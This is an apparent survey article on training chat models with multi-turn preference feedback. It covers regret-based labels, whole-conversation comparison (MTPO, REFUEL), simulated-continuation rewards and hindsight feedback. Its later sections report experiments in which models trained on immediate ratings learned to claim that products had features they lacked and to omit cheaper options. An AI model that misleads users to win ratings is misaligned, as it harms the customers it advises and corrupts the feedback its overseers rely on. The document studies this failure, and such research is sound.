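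The 2023 preprint of Knox and colleagues' paper gives the fullest test of this. The researchers ran 1,080 trials on 90 small grid tasks, using computer-generated preferences based on regret. Each trial compared a policy that took the highest-scoring action with one that maximised the sum of scores. The two performed differently in 75 trials, and in 73 of those the loops correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two, both policies were close to optimal. Adding comparisons that continued past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for every further step, moved the scores towards the right zero point but didn't fully correct them.

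Training a chat model to maximize the sum of its scores over a conversation would reward it for prolonging conversations if typical messages score above zero, and for ending them early if they score below zero. The problem is worse when raters only compare responses to the same prompt, because the zero point can then differ between prompts, and the model could gain by steering users towards prompts where scores happen to be high. Single-turn training avoids these problems because it depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. On this view, a developer who wants a longer horizon can't get one by adding up existing scores and needs different data.

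### Raters can be wrong about what happens next

The argument shows that single-turn training works if raters judge by regret and judge correctly. Regret is a well-established quantity, which Murphy used to choose treatments in 2003. Modelling it directly gave Murphy a similar shortcut, because the best treatment is the one with zero regret, so there is no need to work backwards through the stages. But Murphy estimated regret from what eventually happened to patients, while a reward model estimates it from the opinions of raters who haven't seen what happened.

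Participants in the delivery experiment had a good basis for those opinions. They had learned all the rules, and the van always moved as directed. The researchers made the best route hard to work out from most squares, but bad driving was easy to recognise. Knox and colleagues note that their model assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, and that this is less likely where people have less expertise. Neither of their papers tests the regret model on people rating language-model responses. Their account of chat models is a mathematical reinterpretation of existing methods.

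Raters of conversations have much less information, so they have to guess what the user wants, whether the user will reply and what the reply will be.

Even a moderate error can reverse a preference. In the clarifying-question example, a rater who thinks only 70% of users will reply, instead of 90%, would expect asking to solve 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5% of problems. That is less than the 70% for answering at once, so this rater would choose the direct answer despite looking ahead and caring about the final outcome. Different raters' mistakes may partly cancel out across many comparisons, but a mistake that most raters share becomes part of the reward model.

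Marklund and Van Roy make this their main objection to the regret model. They describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly on a grid. A person chooses a path that moves it left, falsely believing that the robot will go off the left edge and reappear on the right, near the treasure. A learner that knows the true layout and assumes the person knows it too will wrongly conclude that the person wants the robot to be on the left. Marklund and Van Roy add that people often build AI systems to help with decisions they can't make well themselves, where their beliefs are least reliable.

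Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, R(σ) + V(end), which adds the rewards in a segment to whatever value the person expects from its final state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, fitting both R and V recovers the person's goals even if the expectations are wrong. In chess, for example, a person may often prefer sequences that capture the opponent's queen, and the method should attribute this to a belief that the capture helps them win. *SP3O* (2026) also proposes a middle position. Its preference model includes a version of the Q-value, on the grounds that people who watch a segment can extrapolate to later states, but it makes fewer assumptions than the regret model.

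The bootstrapped return seems unlikely to help with single-turn data. To separate the rater's goals from the rater's expectations, the learner needs examples that reach the same states in different ways. But each response in a single-turn comparison leads to its own transcript, which usually appears nowhere else. The data therefore show only the sum of the value the rater sees in the response now and the value the rater expects from it later.

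Zhang and colleagues, including Knox, ran the closest thing to a test on language-model data, an experiment on clarifying questions. Labels based on simulated later turns improved the model's answers, whereas they should have added nothing if ordinary preferences already reflected the later consequences. This suggests that ordinary preferences missed some of the benefit of asking. But the gain was modest, so the result is also compatible with raters foreseeing a good part of what follows.

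### The best follow-up may not be the one the model gives

A rater could predict users perfectly and still give the wrong label, because regret is calculated as if the best possible decisions will follow, and the model that continues the conversation may do worse. In the version of the example with weaker second answers, a rater who imagines an excellent second answer would still choose the question, and training on that choice would lead the model to solve seven fewer problems in every hundred.

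A rater who judges by regret can overvalue a first message that prepares for something the model can't yet do. Murphy warned about the opposite error, in which standard follow-up care makes a good first treatment look worse than it is. In both cases, the evaluator assumes that the later steps will follow a different policy from the one people will encounter.

The problem is realistic. The full title of *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after a clarification as the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn question answering. The study's simulated user gave the needed information only if the model had asked essentially the right question, which helps to distinguish a bad question from a bad use of the reply. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the problem worse because it is meant to stop the trained model from always choosing the top-scoring response. Responses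 in later turns will therefore tend to be worse than those of the best policy, even if the reward model is exact.

Statisticians have faced a similar choice about what to assume about later treatment. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Barrett, Henderson and Rosthøj, 2013) describes James Robins's *blip function*, an alternative to regret. It compares a treatment with a stated reference treatment and assumes that the reference treatment follows at every later stage. Robins argued that clinicians can picture a stated regime more easily than an unspecified optimal one. Raters might likewise judge more accurately if developers asked them to assume that the current model will write the rest of the conversation, and showed them examples of how it continues conversations.

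With this solution, the labels would go out of date as the model improved. A question that is useless today may be worthwhile once training has taught the model to use the replies, so a rater who assumes the best follow-up gives a label that stays correct. Which assumption is better depends on how soon the model is likely to reach the standard the rater has in mind. If the model will be released to users next month, it is probably safer to judge it by what it can do now.

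### Training raters to judge by regret

If raters don't look far enough ahead, developers could try to teach them to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

In the first experiment, one group saw the regret of each path and another saw the partial return. Each group's choices moved towards the number it was shown, compared with those of a control group that saw neither. The experiment was only a check that people can be influenced, since anyone who already knew the regret of every action would not need raters.

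In the second experiment, the researchers taught ten people to calculate regret, gave them practice with feedback and then collected their preferences without showing them numbers. Their choices fitted the regret model significantly better than those of ten untrained people, and their preferences led to near-optimal policies more often. Another group learned the method on the delivery grid and then applied it to a new task with a spaceship. Regret training no longer improved the fit on the new task, although training in partial return did carry over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules was too tiring, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating.

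There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people on the spaceship task already fitted the regret model more closely than people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. This is further evidence that people look ahead without being told to, at least in tasks they understand.

The easiest method was to change the question. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made choices significantly more short-sighted than asking which path people preferred. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved choices slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the task with random tunnels, asking which path people would prefer to start with did move choices significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed that question to encourage a slightly different kind of judgement. The groups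 were too small to settle which wording is best, but the results suggest that telling raters to judge a response only by its immediate quality could suppress foresight they would otherwise use.

Training raters of conversations would be harder. The researchers could calculate the regret of every move on the grid and tell participants when they had judged correctly, but nobody can do this for chat messages. To give raters similar practice, developers would first have to find out which messages led to better results, which is the information they had hoped to get from the raters.

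## The view that whole conversations should be compared

A rater who can't predict where a message will lead could judge the conversation after it ends. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, propose showing raters two finished conversations and asking which is better. Because the raters don't judge individual messages, the training algorithm has to determine which messages made one conversation better than the other.

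### Why a rater needs the rest of the conversation

Shani and colleagues argue that the quality of a message can change dramatically depending on what follows it. In one of their examples, a rater can't compare a clarifying question with a direct answer without seeing how the user reacts and how the chatbot uses the reply. In the other, a seller opens with a very high price, which looks bad on its own but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

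Even a perfect prediction of the rest of a conversation goes out of date as training changes the model, so the argument applies even if raters are careful. Raters who compare finished conversations don't have to predict anything up to the end of the transcript, but they still don't know what the user does afterwards.

### How one preference trains every turn

Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), repeats a cycle:

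1. The current model holds two complete conversations from the same starting point.
2. A preference model, which developers train beforehand on comparisons of finished conversations, estimates how likely a rater is to prefer each one.
3. A second network, the value model, estimates at each turn how likely the conversation is to win the comparison.
4. Training makes a response more likely if it led to a better result than the value model expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one.

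Each response therefore gets its own score, although there is only one verdict at the end. Shani and colleagues define this score as a preference-based Q-value:

Q(x,y) = E[P(the finished conversation beats a rival conversation)] − α · E[drift from the starting model]

Here x is the conversation so far and y is the response. The averages cover everything that might follow, and α sets the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The current model also generates the rival conversation, which always starts from the opening prompt, even if the response under evaluation comes at turn six. A response can therefore be the best way out of a bad position and still belong to a conversation that loses to one that avoided that position.

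The clarifying-question example shows how this works. Asking solves 85.5% of problems and answering at once solves 70%. Suppose the model does each half the time, so it solves 77.75% overall. Suppose also that raters always prefer a conversation that solved the problem to one that didn't, and otherwise choose at random. Without the penalty, the two Q-values are then

- asking: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.855 − 0.7775) = 0.539
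- answering at once: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.7775) = 0.461

In each round, MTPO multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηQ), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the results to sum to one. With η = 10, the model asks 68% of the time after one round and 82% after two.

The Q-values are close together because chance determines many of the comparisons. Telling 54% from 46% reliably would take several hundred conversations with each opening, which is the main drawback of the approach. A rater reads two whole conversations and provides only one bit of information about all the messages in them.

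MTPO looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. It doesn't assume that every conversation has a score. Raters might prefer conversation A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. A policy that picks A, B and C equally often would then be a Nash equilibrium. Once the comparison includes the penalty for drift, there is exactly one equilibrium. Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to it if the Q-values are exact. With a language model, they have to estimate the Q-values and simplify the update.

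### A simulated teacher and a simulated car dealer

To test the method, Shani and colleagues built Education Dialogue, an environment in which a teacher tries to teach a student a topic. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on work, which the teacher doesn't know in advance. A teacher who finds out early can use it for the rest of the lesson. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example lessons, and the researchers used them to train small T5 language models, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, to play both roles. Gemini also supplied the preference labels.

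The researchers compared training on whole lessons with training on two kinds of single-response labels. For one kind, the judge compared two responses by their likely effect on the overall conversation, as a far-sighted rater would. For the other, the researchers continued the lesson from each response to the end, and the judge compared the finished lessons. The table shows how often each whole-conversation method beat ordinary RLHF with these labels, as judged by another language model over 1,600 lessons per comparison.

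| Trained on whole lessons | Against labels from a far-sighted judge | Against labels from continued lessons |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model for whole lessons | 60% | 59% |
| MTPO | 61% | 60% |
| MTPO, mixed with the starting model during self-play | 65% | 63% |

When Gemini Ultra judged the results, the mixed version of MTPO beat training on far-sighted single-response labels 72% of the time with the smaller T5 model and more than 90% of the time with the larger one.

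The two kinds of single-response label performed about equally well, with models trained on the far-sighted judge's labels winning 51.5% of comparisons against models trained on labels from continued lessons. Letting the judge see the rest of the lesson therefore didn't improve the labels for single responses, which gives some support to the view that a judge can look ahead when it tries. The advantage of whole-conversation training must have another source. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels from continued lessons became outdated as the policy changed, and that they covered only comparisons between responses with the same history, not between completely different paths through the lesson.

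Their Car Dealer experiment tests whether preferences carry enough information to replace a numerical reward. A T5 model played a dealer trying to sell a car for the highest price. A model trained directly on the sale price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO, which learned from comparisons of finished sales, reached 58.6, while RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons reached 53.2. The experiment had no single-response baseline, so it doesn't show that a longer horizon helped.

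Language models played the students, customers and judges, so these results are a proof of concept. The instructions for Education Dialogue tell the judge to assess a lesson by features such as clarity, enthusiasm and active participation, and to disregard whether the student understood the topic, so a judge who reads the whole lesson can still prefer a more pleasant lesson to one that taught more.

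### Two continuations from the same point

Comparing two unrelated conversations is an inefficient way to learn about one message, because the conversations may differ at every turn. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) instead compares two conversations that are identical up to a certain turn. Its method, REFUEL, has the current model talk to a simulated user. It then returns to a randomly chosen turn, has the model write a different response there, and continues the conversation to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

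The difference between the two scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference between the Q-values of the two responses, since everything before them is the same. REFUEL then trains the model to satisfy

(1/η) · [ln(π(y)/π_old(y)) − ln(π(y′)/π_old(y′))] = r(conversation with y) − r(conversation with y′)

Here π_old is the policy before the update and π the policy after it. If the conversation with response y scores higher, training raises the probability of y relative to y′ by an amount that depends on the gap between the two scores. The method is very close to direct preference optimisation, which also uses probability ratios, but here the score covers the rest of the conversation. The method needs no separate value model, which saves a lot of memory.

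REFUEL also corrects what statisticians call covariate shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data a model receives in use. Developers often train on stored conversations by treating everything before the last response as a prompt, so the model learns to finish conversations that something else wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier responses, including their mistakes and habits, which it hasn't been trained to do.

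Gao and colleagues tested both corrections on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. A larger Llama model played the user, conversations lasted five turns, and GPT-4 compared the results with the untrained model's. The table gives the average win rate over the five turns for methods that use the same type of update.

| Earlier messages in training | Score covers the last response | Score covers the rest of the conversation |
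|---|---|---|
| From stored conversations | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| From the model itself | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each correction adds two or three percentage points, and the two together add about five. With 500 test conversations, a difference of two or three points could be chance, but each correction also improved results when the researchers applied it separately to two other training algorithms. The methods in the middle and right-hand columns differ in more than their horizon, because those in the right-hand column train responses at every turn and those in the middle column train only the final response.

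The results by turn look more like the medical examples. The method with neither correction did best at the first turn, winning 60% of comparisons, but fell to 48.4% by the fifth. REFUEL won 55.2% at the first turn and 58.6% at the fifth. A developer who evaluated only the first turn would have picked the wrong method. REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model also outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at the fourth and fifth turns, though the larger model had the higher average, at 61.2%.

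In a second test, the user's questions came from existing datasets and didn't depend on the model's answers. REFUEL again did best, winning 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset. There, training on the last response alone won 70.4%, but the method that started from stored conversations and accounted for later turns won only 34.4%. Accounting for later turns can evidently make results worse when the model trains on conversation histories unlike its own.

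### Scoring a response by simulated later turns

It is also possible to keep the single response as the unit of training and change only its score. *CollabLLM* does this with what it calls a multiturn-aware reward:

MR(m) = E[R\*(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation)]

Here m is the response, and R\* scores the whole conversation by combining success at the task, a deduction for the amount of text, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so the simulation stops after a fixed number of turns. The researchers found that two turns gave a good balance between computation and benefit.

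They then kept the goals the same and varied only the horizon, the number of simulated future turns included in the reward. The model trained with rewards based on the response alone did worse at editing documents than models trained with rewards that also covered one to three simulated turns.

Task performance improved by 18.5% on average over the best untrained baseline, but the starting scores were low. For example, accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Ratings of how interactive the model was rose by 46.3%, but this is less informative because a similar rating was part of the reward. A study of 201 people who each wrote a document with an assistant provides better evidence. Those who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who worked with the base model, and they took 10.4% less time. Their ratings also rose as the conversation went on, while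 ratings of the base model fell between the sixth and ninth turns.

On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. It had learned that asking for clarification helps in tasks where users leave a lot unsaid, and it also did so with users who had said enough.

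Zhang and colleagues, whose labels take the next exchange into account, also tried using an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, to pick the best of several clarifying questions. Training Llama 3 on its choices changed the F1 score from 31.5 to 30.9, while training on labels based on the final answers raised it to 36.5. The pattern was similar with Google's Gemma. With Llama 2, the single-turn reward model's choices raised the score from 25.9 to 28.3, and labels based on the final answers raised it to 32.8.

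These figures probably exaggerate the effect of seeing more of the conversation. The labels based on final answers used the known correct answers, which the single-turn reward model had no access to, so part of the gain may come from knowing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure so that human raters could use it too. Each rater would answer the model's question, see how it used the reply, and then say which opening message was better.

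### Turning a long problem into a series of short ones

Single-turn training software can handle long conversations as it is, if developers give it the right reward. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, prove this with a classic result from reinforcement learning. Let Q^π(s,a) be the Q-value of response a in state s when the current policy π writes everything after it. Suppose a new policy π′ does at least as well by this measure in every state:

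E[Q^π(s,a)] with a from π′ ≥ E[Q^π(s,a)] with a from π

Then π′ is at least as good as π over whole conversations. If π′ writes the first message and π writes the rest, the result is by assumption at least as good as if π had written everything. The same is true if π′ also writes the second message, then the third, and so on until it writes the entire conversation.

A developer can therefore deploy the current model, record complete conversations with their results, and label every response with the result of its conversation. An ordinary reward model trained on these labels learns to estimate Q^π. An ordinary single-turn algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the developer repeats the process with the improved model. The developer doesn't have to simulate users during training, because the reward model already estimates the result that tends to follow each response.

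Murphy's alcohol example shows why the cycle has to repeat. Suppose every patient's follow-up is at first monitoring alone. Medication is then the better first treatment, scoring 47 to therapy's 40. In the first round, the clinics would switch to medication, but they would also learn that people who respond to therapy do better with counselling as their follow-up. In the second round, therapy with the improved follow-up scores 50, so therapy becomes the better first treatment. In each round, the clinics judge the first treatment by the follow-up they currently use, so their judgement improves as the follow-up does. Repeating the cycle could also resolve whether raters should assume that the current model or an ideal one will continue the conversation. They can assume the current model as long as developers collect new labels after every round.

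The clinics can discover this only if some patients still start with therapy. Jiang and colleagues note the same limitation. If the deployed model almost never asks a question, the training data for the reward model contain little evidence about what questions lead to. They suggest deliberately varying the model's style during data collection. The data then no longer come from the policy under evaluation, so a more complicated correction is needed.

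They tested the method on six negotiation games between two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, and trained only one of the copies. They retrained it after each of four rounds of 400 conversations. Their single-turn baseline used the same algorithm but credited each message only with the reward that came with the next reply. Higher scores mean better and faster deals in scenarios the model hadn't seen in training.

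| Negotiation | Before training | Reward from the next reply only | Q-value as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a used item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Planning a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

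The longer horizon made almost no difference when the only issue was price. It helped most in three of the games with several issues, where a player can trade something unimportant for something valuable. In two of these, one about dividing books, hats and balls and one about agreeing a job offer, the trained model made such trades more often, though it was given no instructions about strategy. It also revealed its own priorities less often. It had become better at getting what it wanted from the other party. A longer horizon serves whatever goal the developer measures at the end. The exception was the camping game, where a method that simply labeled every message by whether the conversation ended in a deal did best, with 0.54.

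Both columns on the right come from training that updates one response at a time. If updating single responses were the problem, changing the reward wouldn't have helped. The proof and the experiment therefore suggest that the problem with single-turn preference training is what the score covers. A developer could keep the existing software, and even keep comparing two responses to one prompt, and change only how the better response is chosen.

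The labels from continued lessons in Education Dialogue seem to contradict this. They also scored single responses by what followed, but training on them lost to training on whole lessons about 60% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the labels described the policy before training, while Jiang and colleagues measured their Q-values again in every round. If so, the score has to cover later turns and be updated as the model changes. Repeating the Education Dialogue experiment with fresh labels after each round would test this.

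### Tasks that arrive in pieces

All these methods assume that early messages have large effects on later ones. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured such effects in 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split the complete instructions for 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one task, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

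Every model did worse on every task, scoring 39% lower on average than with the complete instructions. On database queries, GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0. Models that received all the pieces in one message scored 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

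The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early, and stick to it when new information arrived. In tasks with a right answer, a wrong guess lowered the score only by making later answers worse, because the model could try again at every turn until the pieces ran out. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message with no conversation before it, but 76.6 when the user repeated them in one message at the end of a conversation, which suggests how much the earlier turns hurt its answers.

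The study is good evidence that early messages have delayed effects that a one-step score would miss. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because it didn't compare models trained in different ways. Single-turn preference training may encourage premature answers, but so might the example answers that developers train models on beforehand. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap may differ in current models. The simulated user also revealed the missing information whether or not the model asked for it, so the test measures whether a model waits to answer more than whether it can ask good questions.

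*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that a model can recover much of the loss without any reward for later turns. The researchers used examples to teach the model to hold back while information was missing, then trained it further to bring its final answer closer to the one it would have given to the complete instructions. Accuracy on the split tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Comparing whole conversations is therefore not the only remedy. But the researchers could teach the model to hold back directly because they already knew that was the right first step. A long-horizon reward is more useful when developers don't know the right first step and want to find it through training.

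### When labels for single turns predict better

*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that judge models, which predict people's ratings, captured annotators' judgements better when they learned from turn-level preferences than when they learned directly from preferences between whole conversations. For the study, 30 full-time annotators judged conversations that mixed text and images. They rated each turn on qualities such as the clarity of the text and the match between text and image, then rated the whole conversation on qualities such as helpfulness and whether the model kept track of the context. The researchers trained the judge models on the resulting 32,459 sets of preferences.

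One possible reason is that overall judgements provide less information. A five-turn conversation can provide five turn-level judgements but only one overall judgement, and a judge model has to infer which of many features explains it. The type of conversation may matter too. Someone can assess a blurred picture, or a caption that doesn't match its image, without seeing what happens next. The dataset contains many such cases, and fewer in which a message that looks poor turns out to be a good start. Annotators had also just scored every turn separately when they gave their overall ratings, which may have influenced those ratings.

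Chen and colleagues measured how accurately a model predicts annotators' opinions, whereas Shani and colleagues used Education Dialogue to test which training produces better conversations. A judge model could predict opinions about single turns very accurately and still teach the wrong first step, if those opinions were short-sighted. A conversation-level label could also be right in principle but too noisy to learn from. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that whole-conversation comparisons need either a lot of data or a good way of dividing the credit among turns.

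Using language models as judges doesn't remove the difficulty. Chen and colleagues tested six large models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same material. The models' scores correlated weakly with people's, at about 0.2 for single turns and between 0.09 and 0.19 for whole conversations. When the models had to pick the better of two options, they agreed with people only 50–55% of the time for both single turns and whole conversations, which is close to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that models judge single turns more accurately, but the results for pairs support this less clearly, because agreement was slightly higher for whole conversations in half of the ten set-ups. Methods such as MTPO depend on a preference model for finished conversations, so the models' weak agreement with people is a practical obstacle, at least for conversations with images.

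Chen and colleagues trained judge models on human ratings of the first few turns of conversations and found that the models could predict some preferences in later turns. Accuracy improved when the training data included more turns, but it declined for turns further ahead. The researchers attribute the decline partly to changes in what users want as a conversation goes on, which would limit how far ahead any reward model could predict preferences from the opening messages.

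## The view that feedback should wait for the outcome

A rater who reads a whole conversation still doesn't see what happens after it ends. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot about televisions may end the chat satisfied and find out only after delivery whether the television does what the chatbot said. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters should judge the conversation after seeing such an outcome, which can be simulated.

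### The model can influence the forecast

A customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the chat hasn't used the television yet, so the rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out. That expectation comes largely from what the chatbot told them. Training can therefore raise ratings either by improving the advice or by making customers more optimistic about the same purchase.

If the model's own words cause a rater to misjudge the outcome, training will tend to favour words that make the mistake larger. This is worse than an ordinary forecasting mistake, such as underestimating how many users will answer a clarifying question, which stays roughly the same whatever the model writes. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. They call the typical result "positive illusion", in which the model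 invents or exaggerates good features and plays down bad ones.

Judging a longer chat doesn't solve this, and the extra messages may even give the model more opportunities to raise the customer's hopes.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two values that a rating might reflect. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user can't see, such as the television's resolution. Let z be the user's state of mind, including whatever the model has led them to believe. EU(s,z) is the user's expected utility over the next N steps if the world is in state s and they act on z.

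Foresight value = E[EU(s,z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs

Hindsight value = E[EU(s,z)], with s drawn from a world model

A world model is anything that predicts states of the world. Here, it is a language model that simulates outcomes. The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what the user buys. In the foresight value, it also affects how good the purchase looks.

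Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting a customer's requirement. It is worth 1 to the customer if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot reports the 20% honestly, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 95%, the customer buys the television. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Ratings based on foresight therefore reward an exaggeration that ratings based on hindsight would penalise.

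The simulator can help even when its estimate is wrong. If it puts the chance at 40%, the exaggeration scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which is too high but still worse than the score for honesty. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot's claims can't raise the estimate. The simulator needs only the customer's choice and the facts about the product to simulate the outcome.

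Some of the simulator's errors can still do harm despite this independence. If the simulator estimated the chance at 60%, the exaggeration would score 0.20 and training would favour it. The model can't change the simulator's errors, but it can learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to see. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that they prefer one outcome to another lies within the range

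sigmoid(β(R − R′ ± γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)))

R and R′ are the total rewards of the two outcomes, β measures how consistently raters choose the better one, γ is the discount factor, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. The term after ± is the largest effect that events beyond the cut-off could have. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this term is 18 when the rater sees no later steps (as in ordinary RLHF), 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. The proof covers only the error from stopping early, not errors from a simulator that shows the wrong outcome.

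### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, a simulated customer wanted a product with one essential feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The experiment covered ten product categories, with eight features for each product. The chatbot could see a table that listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer couldn't see the table and had to ask, although some versions showed the customer the prices. After the chat, the customer bought one of three options or nothing.

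The researchers scored the decision with a simple rule:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that lacks the essential feature scores −1.
- Buying a product that has it scores the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. It visited two shops and picked the chatbot whose service was more satisfactory. Under immediate feedback, it chose before seeing how the purchase turned out. Under "partial hindsight", it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Under "oracle hindsight", it was given the full information. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task, plus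 1,000 for validation, and used them to train two smaller models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They tested the trained models on 1,200 new scenarios.

The table shows the results for Llama 2, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains against a reward model, and DPO stands for direct preference optimisation.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
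|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight simulated by Llama 2 itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Since a purchase can't score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed, and would have done better to buy nothing. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would still have chosen this model, because it scored far higher on that measure than the ones trained with hindsight feedback. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. Utility reached only 0.18, but even a perfect chatbot couldn't always score 1, because in some scenarios no option was suitable.

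The third row tests the claim that an imperfect simulator is good enough. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the much weaker Llama 2 lowered utility by only 0.06. This was an easy test, though, because the simulator only had to work out whether a product had a listed feature.

Under partial hindsight, the model also learned to omit options that the rater would not hear about. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 machines both had them, but the model mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and was told, correctly, that it met the requirement. A rater who never hears about the other dishwashers has no reason to penalise the omission, even though it reduced the customer's utility to 0.81.

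Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, using Llama 3. Both tasks kept the original structure but replaced screen resolution with features such as dietary options or certification. Immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility substantially.

### What happened with real customers

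The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
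|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. Their first ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained model, but not significantly for the other. This is direct evidence against relying on raters' foresight when the model is their only source of information. It is weaker evidence for cases where raters can check a claim or already know the subject. The study also covered only ten scenarios, and the purchases were imaginary, so nobody lost money or ended up with a bad product.

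### Effects on truthfulness

A model that learns to mislead customers might become less truthful in general. Liang and colleagues tested this by running their shopping-trained models on standard truthfulness tests, with no further training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from language models, the hindsight-trained model did better than the one trained on immediate feedback. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up information. On its question-answering part, Llama 3 scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. On its summarization part, the corresponding scores were 58%, 51% and 60%.

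The damage from immediate feedback is clearer here than any benefit from hindsight, since the hindsight-trained model only slightly outperformed the original. Hindsight training helped more on TrustLLM, another set of tests, where it raised average accuracy on tasks about made-up information from 44% to 50%, while immediate feedback lowered it to 43%.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by the same group, looked more closely at what immediate feedback had changed. The group used a table to control the information Llama 3 had about the feature a customer wanted. When the table listed the feature as absent, the model's rate of claiming it was present rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't specify whether the feature was present, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

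The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probabilities it gave to the answers. They concluded that the model hadn't become much more confused about the facts, but that its claims to customers no longer followed them closely. Giving the model better product information would therefore help little if its training rewards it for ignoring that information.

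### Most of the raters were language models

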